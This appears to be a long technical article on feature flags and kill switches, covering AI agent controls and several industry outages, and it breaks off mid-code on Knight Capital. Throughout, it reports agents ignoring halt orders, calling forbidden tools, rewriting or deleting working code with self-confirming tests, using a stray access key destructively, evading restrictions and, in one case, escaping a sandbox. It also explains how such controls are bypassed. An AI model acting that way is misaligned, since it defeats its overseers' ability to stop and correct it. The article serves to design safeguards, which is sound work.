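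An agent may also rewrite the off path itself. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the old instructions in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests, once restored, failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment. An off path is at similar risk if a project's instructions describe only the new behaviour.

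Asking an agent to check its own work can add to the damage. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found that agents working alone usually edited a change when asked to review it, even when the change had no defect.

Finally, an agent may delete the off path because it looks unused. Once a flag is on for everyone, the old function no longer runs, but the team may still need to switch back to it the same night. In *RepoClean* (2026), which tested agents on removing obsolete code, all seven models broke test files that had passed before. In one case, the Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still needed, and an existing test failed. The model had written its own test to confirm that the interface was gone, and that test passed.

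Better instructions may prevent some of these errors. In the experiment with outdated files, adding one sentence to the instructions stopped Codex CLI from rewriting existing code. But Do and colleagues argue that better prompting would not fix the failures they saw, because the agents misused their tools. They reduced those failures by 52% for smolagents and 32% for another agent, OpenHands, by adding guidelines and purpose-built tools. A team can tell the agent to leave the old function alone and also deny it permission to edit the file that contains it.

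### Testing both states

An agent's own tests are weak evidence that the code works with the flag off. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents treat passing their own tests as proof that the work is finished, and so overlook mistakes those tests don't cover. When asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

A stronger check is to run the tests that existed before the agent began, unaltered, with the new flag off. If the agent can edit these tests, the team should restore them first, as the researchers did with Codex CLI. The tests should all pass, since the program should behave as it did before. A failure may mean that the agent edited shared code, changed the off path or deleted it. The team then runs the tests for the new behaviour with the flag on.

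A test system's default settings can leave the code that runs when a flag is off untested. GitLab's ordinary tests turn flags on unless a developer says otherwise, so if a developer or agent forgets to add a test with the flag off, the tests may never run the old code. In Kubernetes, experimental features are normally off by default, so tests may miss the new code instead. *Feature Approvers and Authors Please Read* (Elder, 2026) announces test jobs that run the project's normal tests with those features on. A failure in these jobs doesn't block a change, but Elder strongly advises developers to investigate it.

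Running each state separately still misses the problem with dollars and cents, because each run starts with fresh data. A test has to write with the flag on and read with it off:

```python
def test_old_path_reads_new_records():
    with flag_state("new-refunds", True):
        pay_refund(order)                        # refunds $24
    with flag_state("new-refunds", False):
        assert already_refunded(order) == 24.00  # fails if it finds 2400
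```

Amazon does the same with whole systems. Its engineers install a new version on about half the test servers, then on all of them, and then roll back. They let each stage run until every batch job has run at least once. They use several servers because a test environment with one server per service had missed faults that occur only when old and new versions run together.

Such tests find only the faults that their data trigger. The fault behind the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, for example, occurred only when a policy had blank fields.

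When a test fails, telling the agent helps, but its repair can break other tests. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, telling the agent that verification had failed and letting it attempt one repair raised the share of sequences completed from 51% to 59%. It also raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share in which the agent broke a previously passing test. The team therefore has to rerun the old tests with the flag off after each repair.

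## How can a flag switch off an AI agent that is already running?

A flag can stop a running AI agent if ordinary code checks the flag before each action and blocks the action when the agent or the tool has been switched off. Asking the model to stop is much less reliable. Even a switch that works can leave tasks half finished, and it does nothing about a fault nobody has noticed.

An agent's program calls a language model in a loop. Each time, it sends the model the prompt, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as functions for looking up an order or paying a refund. The model replies with text. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Since only the program can run tools, a flag can stop an action by preventing the program from carrying out the model's request. A flag can also change what the program sends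 to the model.

### What a flag can control

Software engineer Sachin Gupta proposes six kinds of flag for agents in the conference talk *Agents Need Feature Flags* (AI Engineer, 2026). Five set the agent's prompt, its model, the tools it may call, what it remembers between conversations, and how much it may do on its own. The sixth is a kill switch for the whole agent.

Some of these flags have more than two settings. In Gupta's scheme, the flag sets whether an agent recommends an action, prepares it for a person to approve with one click, or carries it out directly. If a support agent starts paying questionable refunds, the team can require approval again, so refunds continue while staff check each one.

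A flag on the prompt or the model usually switches between versions. The flag service supplies the chosen version, but the change has no effect unless the agent's program uses it. For example, LaunchDarkly's *AgentControl* stores prompts and model settings that a team can change without a deployment, but LaunchDarkly never calls the model.

Turning the flag off returns the agent to its earlier prompt and model, but this off path can stop working, as any other can. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, or the old prompt may work poorly with the new model. Gupta recommends testing combinations of settings as well as each setting alone.

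### One tool or the whole agent

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, part of its guidance on building agents, calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline because one feature misbehaves. If a shop's agent miscalculates refunds, staff can switch off its refund tool and customers can still use the agent to track their parcels. Stopping the whole agent sends all of its work to people. Vercel's support agent automates 91% of tickets, so stopping it would leave staff with about eleven times their usual number.

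AWS sells a gateway, a separate server that receives an agent's tool calls and decides which ones to let through. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives a short rule for each kind of switch. Slightly simplified, they are:

```text
// Stop every tool call through the gateway
forbid(principal, action, resource);

// Stop refunds only
forbid(principal,
       action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
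       resource);
```

The `principal` is whoever makes the call, and a `forbid` rule overrides any rule that permits it.

Stopping the whole agent makes sense when the team can't tell which tool is at fault, or when the damage doesn't come from a tool. Gupta describes a group of four agents, two of which reportedly kept calling each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A switch on any one tool might not have ended that loop. Gupta therefore advises teams to build a switch for the whole agent and one for each tool before the other flags.

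### Where the check has to sit

A team can put the check in the prompt, in the agent's own program or at a gateway.

| Place | What happens when a tool is off | How the agent may still act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The model reads an instruction not to use the tool | The model requests the tool anyway |
| Agent's program | The program doesn't run the call | A child agent or another piece of code calls the tool directly |
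| Gateway | A separate server rejects the call | The agent has a key that works without the gateway |

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested the first option with 200 tasks designed to lead a model to use a forbidden tool. The prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate fell to zero for all three.

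These are small or older models, and the experiment required them to choose a tool every time. When Uppala let them decline, Haiku called no tool for 99% of requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, so the forced choice probably inflated its failure rate.

Stopping an agent partway through a task may be harder than keeping it away from a tool. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless server check and sent an order to halt after their first or second command. None of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped. When the order arrived as a message in the conversation, the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. In another test with six models, asking the agent to stop worked in 23% of runs, while code that ended the agent's loop when the halt order arrived stopped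 all 120.

The perfect scores in both experiments follow from the design, since the program blocks the call whatever the model writes. The failure rates apply only to the models tested, and newer ones may obey more often. But a team that relied on obedience would have to measure it again after every model or prompt change.

A check in the agent's own program already runs outside the model. *Agentao* (2026) describes such a program, which allows each proposed call, denies it, or asks a person to confirm it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that such checks are more robust than prompts but become hard to audit when developers scatter them across many tools. AWS's gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also omits from the model's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's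 agent services also check tool calls as agents make them.

A gateway can block all of an agent's tool calls only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools, and this applies even to AWS's gateway, which AWS describes as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a similar gateway, acknowledges that a compromised agent program with its own built-in tools can act without going through it. In an incident from Gupta's talk, a coding agent reportedly found an access key in an unrelated file and used it for a destructive operation on a company's production database. Because an agent could use such a key to bypass the gateway, it should have no working keys except those it needs for the gateway. Munirathinam recommends revoking the agent's credentials or ending its process in an emergency.

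Flags also can't contain a model that breaks out of the system around it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment through an unknown software vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Casalboni (2026), whose employer sells feature flags, concedes in *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* that a flag would not have stopped it.

### Work already in progress

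Turning off a flag may not affect conversations that have already begun. Gupta has seen several teams check the flag only at the start of a session, so a customer already talking to the agent kept getting the old behaviour. This delay is on top of the time the flag change takes to reach the program. A cache of the model's answers can also return replies that the old prompt produced.

The program can avoid the first problem by reading the flags again each time round the loop:

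```python
def run(task):
    while not task.done:
        stop_if_killed(task)            # before each model call
        version = flags.get("support-prompt", fallback="v1")
        reply = model(PROMPTS[version], task.history, TOOL_LIST)
        task.history.append(reply)
        if reply.tool_call:
            task.history.append(call_tool(task, reply.tool_call))
        else:
            task.done = True

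def call_tool(task, call):
    stop_if_killed(task)                # before each action
    if not flags.get("tool." + call.name, fallback=False):
        return call.name + " is switched off. Tell the customer."
    return TOOLS[call.name](call.args)
```

`stop_if_killed` reads the kill switch for the whole agent. If the switch is on, the function saves a record of the task and ends the loop. The check before each model call can stop agents that waste money by sending each other messages without using any tools. The fallback value for each tool's flag is `False`, so the tool stays off if the program can't get the flag's state.

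When the prompt changes partway through a conversation, the agent's earlier messages stay in the history that the program sends to the model. If the faulty prompt led the agent to promise a customer a full refund, the model may still act on that promise. The team may need to pass such conversations to a person.

The program should check a tool's flag immediately before each call, because the model may have chosen the tool while it was still on. Uppala's program checks both when it lists the tools and when the agent calls one. If an agent schedules 500 emails for the next morning and the team then switches off the email tool, the emails will still go out unless the program that sends them also checks the flag.

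Teams can easily overlook child agents, which an agent may start to handle parts of a task. If child agents call the model and the tools directly, the parent's kill switch won't stop them. Gupta calls this the biggest failure he sees and advises teams to run every child agent through the same checks as its parent. Uppala also notes that an agent without permission to use a tool may delegate the work to an agent that has it.

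Stopping an agent between two actions can leave a task in a bad state. For example, an agent handling a coat exchange may have cancelled the original order but not yet placed the new one. Munirathinam proposes that a halted agent take only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state, then report what it did and why it stopped. AWS's rule for stopping every tool call would block that step too. The program therefore needs to record unfinished tasks outside the model so that staff can place the missing order. A team could instead let existing tasks finish while refusing new ones, but that would be a poor choice if the agent was overpaying refunds.

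### What the agent does without the tool

AWS advises teams to decide in advance what an agent will use in place of a disabled tool. AWS calls this substitute a fallback, and it corresponds to the off path of an ordinary flag, not to the fallback value. For example, an agent might search by keyword when its search by meaning is off, or use saved data when live data is unavailable. Without a fallback, switching off one tool may make the whole agent fail.

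AWS tells teams to write down each fallback, so that whoever flips the switch knows what will happen, and to test it alongside the normal behaviour. The test should check that the results are acceptable, since a keyword search can run without errors and still return the wrong products. Teams should also tell users when a feature is unavailable. For some tools, the only sensible fallback is a person, so a shop might queue refund requests for its staff.

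AWS also recommends an alarm for when agents use a fallback more often than usual. If an agent normally falls back on keyword search in 1% of conversations and the figure rises to 8%, the main search has probably broken even though nobody switched it off. AWS offers no measurements of how well this works. The alarm can reveal a tool that fails, but not one that keeps responding but gives worse answers.

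### When the agent tries another route

An agent that can't use one tool may try to finish the task with another. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may find another scanner or upload the file unscanned. A team that switches off a protective tool should therefore also block the actions that depend on it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway rule can check earlier actions in the same session, for instance to require an approval before a transfer.

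Uppala's results suggest that hiding a tool doesn't always stop an agent from trying something else. With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama 3.1 8B still called some tool in 71% of requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. Qwen did so in 14% and Haiku in 1%, so the tendency depends heavily on the model.

Current models also work around restrictions outside experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites and limits in one of the company's own tools, with minimal real-world effect. Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Removing web access closes many routes around restrictions at once, but it also prevents every legitimate use of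 the web in those tests.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, marks an agent correct for reporting that a necessary tool has failed and that it can't complete the task. It marks an agent wrong for working around the failure and presenting the result as complete. AWS's fallbacks are also workarounds, but the team has chosen and tested them beforehand, and the user knows about them.

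The message the agent receives when a call fails makes some difference. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), telling agents why a call had failed reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 across the models tested. The agents then met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. A clear message reduces pointless retries, but the team still has to find out which other tools could have the same effect as the one it disabled. It can switch off the refund tool in a test environment, ask the agent for refunds, and watch what it calls instead.

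### Faults that nobody has traced

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 show how little a fast switch may matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for the three changes behind them:

| Change | In effect | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
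| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April to 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it respond faster. Users soon complained. The company first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the lower default, and Anthropic took a month to decide to reverse the change.

The bug was harder to trace. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test all missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, so an instant switch at that point would have cut at most about a week from the 15 days.

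Anthropic later tested the instruction to keep answers short with a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company immediately removed the instruction.

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt the company was dismissing their complaints.

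A flag on each change could have helped with the diagnosis, by letting engineers compare users who had the change with users who did not. But small losses of quality take many results to detect. Suppose an agent completed 80% of tasks before a change and 77% after it. The approximation used earlier for error rates gives:

```text
n = 7.84 × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / 0.03²
  ≈ 2,900 tasks on each version
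```

A popular product handles that many tasks quickly, but a person or a program has to judge whether each one succeeded. Mediocre code is harder to detect than a crashed request, which produces an error code, because it may look fine until a developer tries to use it.

Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every prompt change, and said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. The second measure might not have exposed the bug, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions.

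## How can a kill switch cause an outage?

Turning off a feature causes an outage if other code depends on it being on. The damage is greatest when the change reaches every server at once, because nobody can catch the fault on a few servers first. A flag service can also cause an outage without anyone touching a switch, by failing or giving programs the wrong flag state.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

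Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, its engineers were working to protect customers against a vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it checks for attacks. The engineers began a gradual rollout that raised the size limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

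During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch. The switch used a separate configuration system, which sends each change to every server within seconds.

The firewall applies a list of rules to each request. Each rule selects some traffic and has an action, such as "block" or "log". A rule with the action "execute" runs a second list of rules, and the testing tool used such a rule to run rules that Cloudflare had not yet offered to customers. Engineers had used the kill switch several times before to disable misbehaving rules, but never on an "execute" rule. They followed the standard procedure this time.

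The program skipped the rule, as it should, and therefore never created the object that holds the second list's results. The code that ran next expected to find that object after any "execute" rule:

```lua
if rule_result.action == "execute" then
  -- the skipped rule has no rule_result.execute, so the next line fails
  rule_result.execute.results =
    ruleset_results[tonumber(rule_result.execute.results_index)]
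end
```

In the Lua language, looking up a field of a missing object is an error, so the proxy, the program that handles each request, returned an error page instead of the website. This happened to almost every request for sites that used both an older version of the proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare served.

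| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:47 | The change starts to reach servers |
| 08:48 | Every server has it |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts go off and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, so this switch was much faster than Google's red button. Most of the 25 minutes passed between the alerts and the reversal. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published two weeks later, reports that the company's security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed.

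The faulty lines had been in the code for years. Checking that `rule_result.execute` exists before using it would have prevented the failure. Cloudflare names four common actions, "block", "log", "skip" and "execute", so testing each with the kill switch on and off takes eight tests, one of which would have failed. Practising only on "block" rules would not have found the fault, however often it was done.

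The same mistake is easy to make with an AI agent's tools. In the agent program shown earlier, a call to a disabled tool returns a sentence to the model. If a developer later adds code that looks for a refund number in every reply from the refund tool, switching off the tool will crash the agent.

Cloudflare later restored the 128-kilobyte limit, whose increase had led to the outage, because the larger limit caused a surge of false positives, in which the firewall mistook harmless requests for attacks.

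### The November outage and the call for more switches

Seventeen days earlier, Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage and decided it needed more kill switches. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the change in database permissions described earlier more than doubled the length of a file used to detect bots. The file lists the traits, or features, that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a program. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the proxy crashed.

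Engineers had trouble working out what was wrong because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating its database servers gradually, and every five minutes a query produced a new file that was good or bad depending on which server ran it. The pattern looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time.

Errors began to reach customers at 11:28. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause, and at 14:30 they restored most traffic by sending out an older one. A kill switch for bot detection could have saved much of the 53 minutes between diagnosis and repair. It would have helped in the first two hours only if someone had tried it on a guess. Engineers sometimes find a fault by turning off suspected features one at a time, which is quicker if each has a switch. Prince's list of repairs included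 "more global kill switches for features".

The December outage shows that adding switches also adds places where software can fail. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, supports kill switches because unexpected failures are inevitable and operators need ways to change a running system. It also argues that every reliability feature makes a system more complex and so creates new ways for it to fail. It adds that two large outages in a month don't prove Cloudflare had become less reliable, because independent accidents often cluster by chance.

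Cloudflare attributes the December fault partly to Lua and says languages with stricter checks on data types prevent this kind of error. Its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have the fault. But in November the Rust proxy returned errors while the older proxy kept serving traffic, with wrong bot scores. A stricter language rules out some mistakes, but the team still has to decide what the program should do when something is missing or too large.

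### Why a switch that acts everywhere at once is dangerous

A kill switch must act quickly on every server to be useful, so it carries the same risk as Meta's fast configuration changes. Reversing a change can do damage even when no flag is involved. At Knight Capital, a rollback increased the firm's losses.

Before the outages, Cloudflare released new software first to its own employees, then to free customers, and then to a growing share of everyone else, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. But changes to settings reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary".

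A rough calculation shows when they are worth the risk. Suppose a fault is spoiling a share *f* of requests and a kill switch would stop it. A staged flip reaches 1% of servers, then 10%, then 50%, then all of them, with a ten-minute check after each of the first three steps. An instant flip takes no time, but there is a chance *q* that it breaks every request for 25 minutes, the length of Cloudflare's outage. The average losses, in minutes of full traffic, are:

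```text
Staged flip:   f × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) × 10  ≈  24f
Instant flip:  q × 25                         =  25q
```

The two are nearly equal when *f* equals *q*. If the original fault spoils 5% of requests, an instant flip is better unless it has more than about a 5% chance of breaking everything. This assumes that the first step would expose a bad flip before it did much harm.

On 5 December, Cloudflare used an emergency tool for routine maintenance. The testing tool wasn't harming anyone, so *f* was zero. A staged flip would not have affected customers, except perhaps by briefly delaying the React protection, which was already going out gradually.

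### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the repairs were complete. The main repair is Snapstone, a system that bundles a settings change into a package and releases it in stages. It monitors the health of the servers that have the change and automatically reverses the change if their health gets worse. Cloudflare says Snapstone can handle both data files, like the one behind the November outage, and control flags, like the one behind the December outage.

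Snapstone would probably have contained the December failure, since nearly every request to the affected sites failed. But the first stage would have needed to include a site with the older proxy and the standard firewall rules. If every site in that stage had used the newer proxy, the checks would have passed and the fault would have appeared at a later stage. The first group therefore has to be small and still represent the different ways customers use the product.

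Cloudflare also changed how its software handles bad settings. If a program can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good one, it either carries on with reduced functions or stops, depending on what the team chose beforehand.

A third set of repairs concerns emergency access. Cloudflare's staff reach their internal tools through the company's own security products, so an outage could lock them out. In the November outage, customers who were not already logged in could not get into their control panel, because its login page depended on a service that had failed. They could not use the panel even to turn off the feature that was causing trouble. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to get into 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026.

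Finally, Cloudflare wrote coding rules and has AI systems check all its code against them. One rule bans a Rust command, `.unwrap()`, that crashes the program if a value is missing or invalid. The company says these rules would have stopped both outages before the code was merged. This claim is credible for November, because a reviewer can search for the banned command. In December, however, the reviewer would have had to realise that a kill switch could leave an object missing, which nobody had noticed in years.

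### What staging costs in an emergency

Microsoft's Azure Front Door service, like Cloudflare's network, carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Changes to a customer's settings used to spread worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes. After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft added stages and longer checks, which increased the time to about 45 minutes, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*. Customers also had to wait that long for a new firewall rule to block an attacker.

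*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time was down to about 20 minutes by March 2026. Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives a time of up to 15 minutes. Microsoft recovered some of the speed by adding a separate process on every server to load new settings before the processes that serve customers do. In a January 2026 drill, engineers deliberately sent this process faulty settings. It crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected.

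A test of a kill switch would need to run sample requests with the switch flipped, including requests that use each kind of rule. Checking that a setting loads safely would not have exposed Cloudflare's December fault, which appeared only when the proxy handled a request.

Stages can be much shorter than ten minutes if the team is looking only for severe faults. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes the health checks that Cloudflare uses for software. Its example measures the share of requests that failed over the past 10 minutes, with a limit of 0.1%. If traffic is steady and every request starts to fail, that share passes the limit after 0.6 seconds, which is 0.1% of 10 minutes. Collecting the measurements takes longer, and on 5 December the alerts came about three minutes after the change. With three-minute checks, the total for the staged flip in the calculation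 above would fall from 24*f* minutes to about 7*f*.

Short checks miss faults that take time to appear. In Microsoft's outage of 29 October 2025, servers accepted a bad configuration and passed every health check, then crashed later while clearing old data from memory. By that time the configuration had gone through all the stages and replaced the saved "last known good" copy that engineers would have used to recover. Microsoft now makes servers finish processing a configuration before they report success. Keeping several older copies also helps, and Microsoft's engineers can now return to any of them with one click.

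Staging every change may not be worthwhile for smaller companies. Gergely argues in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that staging slows both development and deployment, and makes sense only when stability matters more than speed. A company can still release often in stages, as Cloudflare does. One of its systems started more than 50 deployments in a week, often with several under way at once. Each change takes longer, though, and a small company also has to build or buy the tools for staging. Testing the off state takes much less work and would have been enough to prevent Cloudflare's December outage.

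AI may make staging worthwhile for more companies. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), a podcast about how the company releases changes to settings, argues that faster AI-assisted development increases the need for safeguards.

### Which switches should stay instant

Cloudflare says that changes to its settings no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", but it doesn't say which changes still do. The calculation above suggests using instant flips only when serious harm is already happening and the team has tested the off state.

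| Flip | Speed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop an AI agent's refund tool while it is overpaying | Instant | Every minute costs money, and refunds can wait for staff |
| Turn off new code that crashes most requests | Instant | A bad flip can do little extra damage |
| Turn off a feature that makes pages slightly slow | Staged over a few minutes | The harm is mild |
| Turn off an unused internal tool | Staged | Nobody is waiting |
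| Turn a feature back on after an incident | Staged | The original fault may still be there |

Engineers may be tempted to use a fast route even when there is no emergency. In Microsoft's outage of 9 October 2025, the staged system had correctly blocked bad data, but engineers bypassed it while cleaning up by hand. The data spread and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. Like Cloudflare's engineers in December, they were only doing maintenance. Microsoft has since removed the bypass and sends clean-up work through the same stages as everything else. A company that wants to keep a fast route could limit it to a short list of tested switches.

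Another option is to limit what an urgent change does. In November 2026 Cloudflare (2026) released six firewall rules against Java4Shell, a serious flaw in Java. By default they only log suspicious requests. A faulty rule therefore fills a log with false alarms without blocking visitors, but the rules also stop no attacks until a customer sets them to block. A kill switch can't be tested this way during an emergency, because it only helps if it changes what the program does.

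### When the flag service fails

A company that puts all its features behind flags depends on the system that delivers the flags. On 3 February 2026, a fault in OpenAI's flag system stopped many people from logging in to ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) traces the outage to a new way of caching flag states, which it calls "feature gates". The change produced a type of data that other programs were not written to accept, so they rejected it. OpenAI had tried the change in a staging environment without seeing the problem.

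OpenAI had put the new caching behind its own flag. Engineers turned that flag off, and most regions recovered within 51 minutes of the first errors at 12:12 Pacific time. One region did not recover until 15:05 because people and programs there had kept retrying failed logins. The extra traffic slowed the system that distributes settings, including the flag change that would end the outage. A flag can therefore be a poor way to repair the flag system, and a team needs another way to change the setting, such as editing a file on the servers.

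A flag service run by another company can also fail. On 20 October 2025, a large AWS outage affected LaunchDarkly, and for hours some of its customers could not log in to change their flags. LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving* (2025) says that most programs on customers' servers could still receive updates then. While AWS was recovering, LaunchDarkly made a change meant to reduce the load on its own systems. The change sent traffic along an old route with empty caches, programs retried in huge numbers, and about 99% of connections from customers' servers failed. LaunchDarkly's streaming in the United States took more than 12 hours to recover fully.

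A customer whose product also ran on AWS could have needed a kill switch at exactly the time when it was out of reach.

Programs that are already running usually keep working when the flag service fails, because they keep flag states in memory. In a 12-minute failure in August 2026, described in LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026), servers with an open streaming connection were unaffected and only those making a new one had trouble. But a program can stay cut off after the service recovers. During an outage on 10 July 2026, some programs treated the failure as an invalid access key and stopped trying to connect. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) warned customers that these programs might receive no flag changes until someone restarted them. If a team had flipped a kill switch that afternoon,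 the web page would have shown the new state while some servers kept using the old one. Teams can guard against this by having each program report the flag states it is using.

A flag service can also work perfectly and deliver the wrong answer. Appfarm, which provides a platform for building business apps, lets customers decide when a new version reaches the apps their users rely on. Only customers' development environments, where they build and test, update automatically each week. Appfarm's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a flag that was supposed to turn on a feature according to the version an environment was running. Simplified, the mistake looked like this:

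```python
# Wrong: the customer's newest version, usually in development
new_flows = solution.current_version >= REQUIRED

# Right: the version that this environment is running
new_flows = environment.version >= REQUIRED
```

When a development environment updated, the flag could also turn on in the same customer's live app. The feature had run for a week with a smaller group of customers with no visible problems. On 7 May it reached the group that contains most customers. Support requests rose during the morning, and Appfarm turned the flag off everywhere at 10:47. One customer replied to the post that the problems had begun on 5 May, and Appfarm confirmed that it had activated the flag earlier for some customers.

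The kill switch worked, but Appfarm could not produce a reliable list of the customers affected, because their apps had behaved differently without crashing. Automatic health checks that count errors would have missed the problem for the same reason. Appfarm now plans to review the targeting rules of every active flag and to test such rules more strictly.

### Choosing a fallback value

A program loses its in-memory copy of the flag states when it restarts, so it should also save a copy to disk. Suppose a team uses `killswitch.new-pricing` from the first section to turn off pricing code that crashes. If a server with no saved copy restarts while the flag service is down, it uses the fallback value, `False`, and runs the faulty code again. The server may then crash and restart repeatedly.

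The fallback value matters when there is no earlier state, for example on a newly installed server. The team has to decide which mistake would be worse, running a feature that should be off or withholding one that should be on. Let *p* be the chance that the feature should be off at that moment, *A* the cost of running it wrongly and *B* the cost of withholding it wrongly. The feature should run if:

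```text
p × A  <  (1 − p) × B
```

If a team uses a kill switch for ten hours a year, the probability *p* that the feature should be off at any given moment is about 0.1%. The feature should run by default unless wrongly running it does about 875 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it. This explains why kill switches normally leave the feature on. But *p* is higher during a flag service outage if the same cloud failure has also damaged the product, so a team should not rely too heavily on the yearly average.

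*A* may be large enough to reverse the answer for features that can do serious or permanent harm. That supports the `False` fallback for the agent's refund tool, since staff can pay the refunds later.

Safety checks need separate thought because turning one off removes a protection. A system fails open if it lets requests through when a check is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks them. Cloudflare now lets traffic through without a bot score when bot detection fails and no earlier settings are available. A few unwanted bots do less harm to most websites than an outage. Checks on who may read medical records and limits on how much an agent may spend should fail closed. Cloudflare has said it will probably let customers choose for some services, since a ticket seller under attack from bots may prefer to block everyone for a few minutes.

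The fallback value also has to be distinct from any real value. In November, Cloudflare's older proxy could not calculate bot scores and gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers' rules treated visitors with a score of zero as bots, so sites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people. A separate value for "unknown" would have let each customer decide how to treat visitors without a score.

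The right fallback value can change as a feature matures. Before a gradual rollout, the new search should fall back to off. A year after everyone has moved to it, a fallback of `False` would make a newly started server run old code that nobody has used in months. The team should change the fallback to `True` when the rollout finishes, or remove the flag. Until it does either, it should keep running its tests with the flag service unreachable and no saved copy, so that at least one test uses the fallback value.

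## What happened when Knight Capital reused an old flag?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the same flag started new code on seven of Knight Capital's servers and long-abandoned code on the eighth. The abandoned code bought and sold shares for 45 minutes, and the trading firm lost more than $460 million on those trades. Knight's engineers made the problem worse by reinstalling the previous version of the software, which is what most teams would do after a bad deployment.

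Most of the public facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. A second account, *The Knight Capital Disaster*, draws on public sources and on people who worked at Knight at the time. Its author admits the story is second- or third-hand, and it differs from the order on some details, including the number of servers.

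### How one flag came to have two meanings

Knight handled about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. Its order router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill each one.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still start it. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. Knight's code is not public, but the effect was roughly this:

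```python
# Before 2005
while filled < parent.shares:
    filled += send_child_order(parent)

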